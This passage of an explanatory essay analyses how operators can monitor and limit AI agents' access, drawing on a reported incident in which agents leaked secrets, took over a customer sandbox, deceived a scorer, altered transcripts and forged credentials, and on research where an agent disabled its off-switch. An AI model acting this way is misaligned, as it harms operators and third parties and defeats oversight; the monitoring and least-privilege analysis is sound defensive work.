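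OpenAI also has rules for acting on the alerts. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone to respond at once, at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers. This addresses the failure of 27 June more directly than any improvement in detection would. If the alert of 19 July had paged staff immediately under the same rule, the deadline for pausing would have been 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets.

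OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Production credentials first leaked from Hugging Face early on 11 July, so the team would have been paged no later than early on 10 July. That would have been in time to protect Hugging Face if staff had stopped the runs. It might not have protected Modal's customer, whose sandbox the agents took over on 9 July. OpenAI does not specify which activity would have triggered the page.

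The claim is retrospective, and it comes from the company whose safeguards had failed. OpenAI improved its searches for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the monitor's designers already knew what to look for. The company has not published the monitor's false-alarm rate. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim, because OpenAI's planned remedies were outside their remit. A fairer test would use new runs in which outsiders arrange for some agents to gain standing access in ways the monitor's designers have not seen.

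There is still good reason to expect the method to work on models like these. The agents in July wrote openly about their plans, including their attempts to deceive the scorer, so a monitor that could read ordinary English would have had ample evidence. This openness may not last if training penalises the written reasoning, because agents could learn to leave a plan out of the text while still carrying it out. OpenAI also plans to discourage misaligned behaviour during training with reward models, which score what an agent does, but it is unclear from its description whether they will score the reasoning.

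Agents altered parts of some transcripts in July, so an operator should keep the records it monitors where agents can't reach them.

Auto-review intervenes earlier, before an action happens. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, a second model can examine any action that needs higher permissions and then either block it or ask the user. OpenAI ran this reviewer on transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. This result is preliminary and, like the claim about chain-of-thought monitoring, comes from OpenAI itself after the incident. It also doesn't show what the agents would have done after a refusal, because the actions in the transcripts had already happened.

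That omission matters because the agents in July were very persistent. Suppose that a reviewer misses 10% of attempts to create an administrator account, and that each attempt is independent of the others. An agent that may keep trying will succeed within ten attempts with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

If the first flag ends the run, the agent succeeds only when the reviewer misses its first attempt, which happens 10% of the time. A model's real attempts resemble each other, so the reviewer might miss all of them or none, but ending the run early helps in either case.

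### A thousand false alarms for nine true ones

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose an operator runs agents a million times in a year and ten of those runs leave standing access behind. A monitor that detects 90% of such runs and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others would catch nine of the ten and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

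| | Runs | Alerts | No alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave standing access | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Leave none | 999,990 | About 1,000 | About 998,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | About 1,009 | About 998,991 |

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is true. In general, if b is the share of runs that leave standing access, d the detection rate and f the rate of false alarms, the share of alerts that are true is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

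At 15 minutes per alert, checking all 1,009 would take about 250 hours. Someone checking them in random order would reach the first true alert after about 100 false ones, on average. By then it would be natural to expect the next alert to be false too.

The assumed rate is low but plausible. Anthropic found intrusions in six of the 141,006 runs it searched, about four times the assumed rate, although an intrusion does not always leave standing access.

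Raising the detection rate barely improves the ratio of true to false alerts, because even a perfect monitor would add only one true alert. Reducing false alarms helps more. If a second, independent check confirms 90% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones, about eight true alerts and ten false ones remain, but the operator now misses about two of the ten runs instead of one. Connecting signals, as Hugging Face eventually did, works this way, though two checks that use the same log are unlikely to be independent.

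The result also depends on which runs the operator monitors. In AISI's comparison, ten of 122 runs included unsanctioned actions on the live internet. On average, a monitor with the same accuracy would flag nine of those ten and raise about 0.1 false alarms on the other 112. An alert from a cybersecurity test without the usual safeguards is therefore much more likely to be correct than the same alert from ordinary office work. This counts against letting the evaluation continue on 27 June, even if most port-sweep alerts elsewhere in the company were harmless.

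An operator can act on an alert before investigating it. If every alert automatically paused its run, the monitor in the first example would interrupt about 0.1% of the operator's runs by mistake. This would cause little disruption if paused runs can resume, and staff could check the alerts during working hours. Pausing a run does not revoke anything the agent has gained, so the inventory comparison would have to start at the pause, without waiting for someone to check the alert.

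## Limiting access as well as spending

An operator can cap an agent's spending because the bill is a single number. To cap access in the same way, the operator needs a number that measures how much the agent controls. The number of systems the agent can reach is a rough measure, and it can rise more than tenfold while the bill rises by a cent.

### Counting what an agent can reach

A directed graph can show what each agent is able to reach. Every agent, credential, account and system is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if whoever controls the first can use or obtain the second. An agent can reach a system if a path of arrows, of any length, leads from the agent to the system. For example, an agent with a key to a server can also use any credential it finds on that server, and then anything that credential gives access to.

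A hypothetical agent maintains a company's website under a $20 spending cap. Its three credentials let it read the documentation, change the website's code and change a test server. After spending $6.00, it asks an administrator for access to one more tool. The administrator is in a hurry and approves a credential for the company's identity service, which can issue credentials for 36 other systems. The figures below assume that each request costs 1.4 cents, as in the earlier example of a one-year key.

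| | Before | After the approval | After issuing all 36 credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials held | 3 | 4 | 40 |
| Systems within reach | 3 | 40 | 40 |
| Bill | $6.00 | $6.01 | $6.52 |

The reach rises to 40 as soon as the administrator approves the request, before the agent has issued any credentials. An inventory comparison at that point would show one new credential, so the reader has to know that it can issue others.

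A public wiki and a payroll database each add one to the count. An operator can correct for this by weighting each kind of access. Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. On that scale the website agent starts with 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. If it gains administrator rights over the identity service and can issue only read-only credentials for the rest, its score rises to 52. If it can issue administrator credentials for the rest, its score rises to 340, although the number of systems is 40 in both cases. The scores depend on the choice of weights.

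A bigger weakness is that the operator can only count the access paths it knows about. At PocketOS, nobody had recorded the path from a forgotten file to the production database.

### Whether a right can ever leak

The count also depends on the operator knowing how the graph can change. In a real system, file owners can share files and administrators can create accounts, so users keep adding points and arrows to the graph. An operator would like to know whether any sequence of permitted steps could give an agent a particular right.

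*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proves that no general method can determine whether a computer's starting permissions are safe for a given right, meaning that no sequence of commands can leak it. The paper represents permissions as a table, with a row for each subject (a user or a running program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. It leaks a right if it adds that right to a cell that did not contain it.

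A leak in this sense may be harmless, since sharing a right always counts as one. For a useful check, an administrator takes the table of access rights, removes the people trusted to share the right sensibly, and then checks whether anyone else could pass it on.

The proof shows that such a table can imitate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A subject stands for each cell of the tape, and a right that the subject has over itself stands for the symbol in the cell. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. Harrison and colleagues arrange the commands so that one particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach that state. Whether a right will leak is therefore undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine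 it for every table and set of commands.

The imitation depends on creating subjects without limit. If the commands cannot create anything, an algorithm can always find the answer, though it probably needs time exponential in the size of the table. Agents create accounts and keys as part of ordinary work, so the harder case applies to them.

The theorem leaves open the possibility of proving that one company's arrangement of permissions is safe, as Harrison and colleagues point out. They also give an algorithm for checking safety in systems where each command performs only one operation, though they consider such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later reported two errors in the original paper. One is in the proof of how hard it is to decide whether these restricted systems are safe, which the undecidability proof does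 not rely on.

Restricting the rules can make the question easy. According to *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a textbook on computer security, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 for which an algorithm can answer it in time proportional to the system's size. This is the take-grant model, which represents permissions as a graph and allows four kinds of change:

- **Take:** a subject with the "take" right over a point can acquire any right that the point has.
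- **Grant:** a subject with the "grant" right over a point can give it any of the subject's own rights.
- **Create:** a subject can add a new point and have rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up rights that it has.

If the website agent had the "take" right over the identity service, and that service could write to a customer database, the agent could acquire write access to the database too. The algorithm finds such chains even though subjects can create any number of points.

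The model is fast because its rules are simple, but the four basic rules do not cover a right that expires after an hour or one that needs two managers' approval. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, extended the model and used it to look for weaknesses in an existing computer system. It concluded that the model can find real flaws with the right extensions.

An operator can also settle for an overestimate by counting every credential an agent could issue as one it already has, and ignoring expiry dates and approvals. The resulting reach may be too large, but it is quick to calculate and will not omit any system for which the operator has drawn the arrows. The figure of 40 is this kind of estimate.

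### Penalties for gained power and lost options

Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to make an agent limit its own effects by subtracting a penalty from its reward. They were originally concerned with side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase that stands on its shortest route.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise lost options. A state is a complete description of the agent's surroundings. Let reach(x, y) measure how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already there, smaller if getting there takes many steps, and 0 if it is impossible. Let s be the current state and s′ the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at its last step. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states y in the set S:

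penalty = (1 / |S|) × Σ max(reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0).

The agent's total reward is its reward for the task minus β times this penalty, where the designer chooses β. Because of the "max", a state that becomes easier to reach adds nothing to the penalty. An agent that deletes a database is penalized because it can no longer reach any state in which the database exists. The website agent is not penalized for gaining access to 37 systems, because it has lost no options. Relative reachability therefore discourages destructive actions but does not limit the collection of keys.

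Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalise change in either direction. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent does not pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward that the agent could expect to collect for goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

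and the agent's adjusted reward is

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the reward for the task and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the website example, suppose each of the 40 systems has one auxiliary goal, worth 1 if the agent can reach the system and 0 otherwise. Suppose also the administrator's offer lapses unless the agent accepts it immediately. Doing nothing leaves a total of 3 and accepting gives 40, so the penalty is 37. Dividing by 3 gives about 12.3. With λ at 0.67, the paper's default, the agent loses about 8.3 by accepting. If the task is worth 1, the agent should decline.

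If the offer stays open, however, the penalty for accepting is close to zero, because an agent that does nothing now could still reach all 40 systems one step later. An agent that can create a key whenever it likes therefore receives almost no penalty for creating one, since the formula counts the opportunity as power the agent already had. Turner and colleagues solve a similar problem with delayed effects by comparing simulated futures several steps ahead, but that would not help here because the offer would be open in both futures.

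They tested the method in five small grid worlds, each designed around one kind of bad behaviour. An agent with the full method and a perfect model of its world behaved well in all five, while one using relative reachability did so in three. In one of its failures, the relative reachability agent disabled its own off-switch. Relative reachability did not penalise this because staying switched on takes away no options, whereas attainable utility preservation penalises the options an agent gains by avoiding shutdown. Surprisingly, as few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects, which suggests designers need not know exactly what to protect. But with λ above 1, the agent never reached its goal.

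Another possible measure of control is empowerment, which uses information theory to quantify how strongly an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Turner and colleagues object that the measurement depends on how the designer encodes the actions, so two descriptions of the same agent can give different scores.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's summary of the research, reports that attainable utility preservation scales to more complex environments. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by replacing the Q-values with any scoring function the designer chooses and adjusting the penalty's weight while the system runs, which gives a formal guarantee on how often the agent violates a limit. A low rate of violations is useful against small, repeated harms but less reassuring for credentials, because a single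 violation may give an agent a key that works for a year.

None of these methods gives an operator a cap on access to switch on. They penalize the agent for gaining access, and a large enough task reward can still outweigh the penalty. They also need estimates of what the agent could achieve after each possible action, which are available in a grid world but hard to get for an agent on the open internet. And most operators pay to use a model that someone else has trained, so they can't change its reward.

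### Permissions computed for each task

Computer security takes a more direct approach by refusing access that a task does not need. This is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder gave its standard formulation in 1975. Few organisations follow it closely. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Agents don't make up for this by choosing tools carefully. In another study they cite, six of eleven agents tested across 544 scenarios picked an overpowered tool more than 30% of the time when a weaker one would have been enough.

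Companies usually give people permissions by role, because working out a new set for every task would take too long. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and predict which permissions the task needs. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) built and tested such a program, a small language model that reads only the task description and can run on the company's own machines. The agent receives a permission only if the department's role allows it and the model predicts that the task needs it. Other rules remove dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database while sending requests to outside websites.

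The data are 600 synthetic tasks from six departments of an invented company, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it needs. Noyan trained the model on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. High-risk permissions count as 3, medium-risk ones as 2 and low-risk ones as 1, so an agent with all 15 has an exposure of 31.

| Limits in use | Exposure removed | Tasks denied a needed permission |
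|---|---|---|
| None: every task gets all 15 permissions | 0% | 0% |
| Department's role | 27.9% | 2% |
| Model's prediction | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |

The model removes about three times as much exposure as the role limits do, but it leaves more than a fifth of tasks without a permission they need. These tasks would fail or wait for a person to grant the permission, unless the agent found another way to finish. With only 100 test tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 32%. No agent attempted the tasks, so the figures are based on missing permissions, not observed failures.

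The exposure figure also overstates the benefit, because it counts the removal of permissions that a task needed. A program that refused everything would remove 100%. Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for real use: denying a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and a precision (the share of granted permissions that were needed, averaged over the 15 types) of at least 0.90. No setting met both. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model tested for comparison, denied a needed permission in only 11% of tasks, but it granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model at the same setting.

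Narrower permissions might help more than a better model. A third of the remaining weighted excess came from one permission, the right to read databases, which covers both harmless and sensitive data. Railway's access tokens had a similar fault, since a token that could change a domain could also delete storage.

The rules against dangerous combinations made no difference while the model was working. When Noyan bypassed the model, the rules removed 11.5–13.6% of the exposure that role limits left in three departments, and blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. All the tasks were benign, so the study does not measure what happens when someone writes a task description to mislead the model. Noyan expects the model to grant too much in that case.

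At the same 23% rate, staff at a company that runs 1,000 tasks a day would receive about 230 requests for extra permissions. If they approved nearly all of them without reviewing them, as users of coding agents tend to do, the company would lose much of the benefit of limiting access.

### Renting authority by the minute

Parkinson and colleagues would let permissions change during a task. Their proposal, elastic least privilege, gives each agent a small baseline of authority and lets it borrow more within limits set by its owner. Each loan is a lease that ends automatically. A longer lease is available for a weaker permission, for example 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. The agent pays for what it holds from a budget that refills over time, at a rate per minute of

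s × Σ hw,

where w is the weight of each borrowed permission, h rises when the agent makes repeated requests, and s rises as it approaches a forbidden combination. The main forbidden combination is exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something outside. With one of these present, s is 1.5. With two it is 3, and the issuer refuses the third at any price.

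In their worked example, a coding agent has a budget of 600 units that refills at 5 a minute. To repair a failing build, it borrows read access for six minutes to find the fault, then adds write access for another six. This uses 93 units, whereas borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240. In a second task, hidden instructions lead the agent to collect private code. It gets read access to eight private repositories, holding access to each for 11 to 18 minutes, until the budget runs out and the issuer withdraws all of it. The budget limits how much the agent can read, but a fixed rule prevents the leak. Under that rule, the issuer refuses the agent's attempts to publish the code because they would complete the forbidden combination.

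These figures come from a short simulation with illustrative settings, not a sample of real tasks, and nobody has measured how many tasks would fail. Some certainly would, because the rule also stops an agent from moving private code to a public repository when the owner wants it moved, unless the owner approves an exception. Nobody knows whether agents would take the prices into account, either. A person might save their allowance to avoid an audit, but an agent has no reason to unless the system gives it one.

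A budget that refills has the same loophole as a spending cap that resets. In the example, reading one public repository uses about 1.6 units a minute if the agent renews the lease every hour. The budget refills at 5 units a minute, so the agent could keep that access for as long as its session lasts.

Parkinson and colleagues recommend either denying agents any authority whose misuse can't be undone or requiring approval for each use. Tomašev and colleagues also want stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or emailing an outsider. Even a very short lease doesn't make such actions safe, because they can take only seconds, as the nine-second incident at PocketOS showed.

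### Expiry dates and keys that cannot be copied

Automatic expiry is the simplest limit on standing access, because it works even if everyone has forgotten the credential. If someone copies a credential at a random moment in its life, it will stay valid for half its lifetime on average, which is six months for a one-year key and 30 minutes for a one-hour key. Legitimate jobs also stop when their credentials expire, so somebody has to arrange renewals. If a job can renew its own credential indefinitely, the expiry date no longer limits the job's access.

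A credential that can create others needs an extra rule about expiry. The website agent's new credential might last only an hour, but during that hour the agent could create 36 keys that each last a year. The issuer has to ensure that no new credential outlasts the one used to create it.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) includes this rule in a design for credentials that agents cannot copy. Credentials that can be copied are common. An analysis that Ganesan cites found that 53% of 5,205 open-source tool servers relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. A survey of public GitHub pages found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for such servers, and 2,117 of them were still valid.

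In the proposed design, a separate program called the authenticator keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware, such as a chip that can sign messages without releasing the key. A person signs a mandate listing the services the agent may use, the actions it may take and the date its permission ends. When the agent requests an action, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs the request. The service then issues a short-lived access token that works only with the key in the hardware. For high-risk actions, a person must approve the specific request on their own device.

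If an agent posted such an access token on a message board, the other agents could not use it from their own machines. This would remove one of the main advantages that agents had in the attack on Hugging Face, where any agent could use what another had found. The agent with the key could still misuse everything its mandate allowed, or carry out requests for the others.

Nobody has built the full system, so its cost, its reliability and the number of tasks it would block are unknown. Ganesan acknowledges that an intruder with administrator rights on the machine could defeat the check that identifies which program is requesting a signature. OpenAI's agents obtained such rights in July. The design also needs services to accept the new credentials, and as long as a service still accepts ordinary access tokens, an agent can use one it finds.

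### Can an agent misuse a credential it never received?

Noyan writes that a credential missing from an agent's context "cannot be misused", however well the agent reasons or evades its monitors. This is a strong argument for withholding access, because a more capable agent gains nothing from its ability if the key does not exist. It is true of credentials that the operator would otherwise have issued. An agent's authority can also come from elsewhere:

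A = A(issued) ∪ A(found) ∪ A(opened) ∪ A(forged).

Withholding credentials reduces only A(issued). Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has the same limit, because an issuer can measure only the authority it has issued.

| Source of the credential | Does withholding stop it? | What else can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator issues it for the task | Yes | Narrow scope and an early expiry date |
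| Staff left it in a file, as at PocketOS | Only if the agent cannot read the file | Removing stored credentials, narrower scope |
| A stranger leaked it, as in the attack on Hugging Face | No | Limits on network access, revocation by its owner |
| The agent opens an account on a public website | No | Limits on network access, the website's own checks |
| The agent forges it with a stolen signing key | No | Keeping the signing key in hardware, replacing it after a theft |

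Keeping the signing key in secure hardware would have made the forgery on OpenAI's package server harder to repeat. Agents running code on the server might still have asked the hardware to sign an access token, but they could not have left a copy of the key for later runs to find. Ganesan's design does not cover this case, because it assumes that nobody has taken over the service that issues credentials.

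Network access is the limit an operator has most control over when an agent obtains credentials that the operator did not issue. A leaked access token is useless to an agent that cannot contact the site it is for. But many tasks need the internet, and an approved site may let an agent do more than the operator intended. Hugging Face is a reasonable site to approve for an agent that works with AI models, but in May OpenAI's agents used it to run relays to the rest of the web. The operator could route all traffic through a gateway that removes any credential the operator did not issue. To find those credentials, the gateway would have to decrypt the agent's traffic, and it would then hold valuable secrets of its own.
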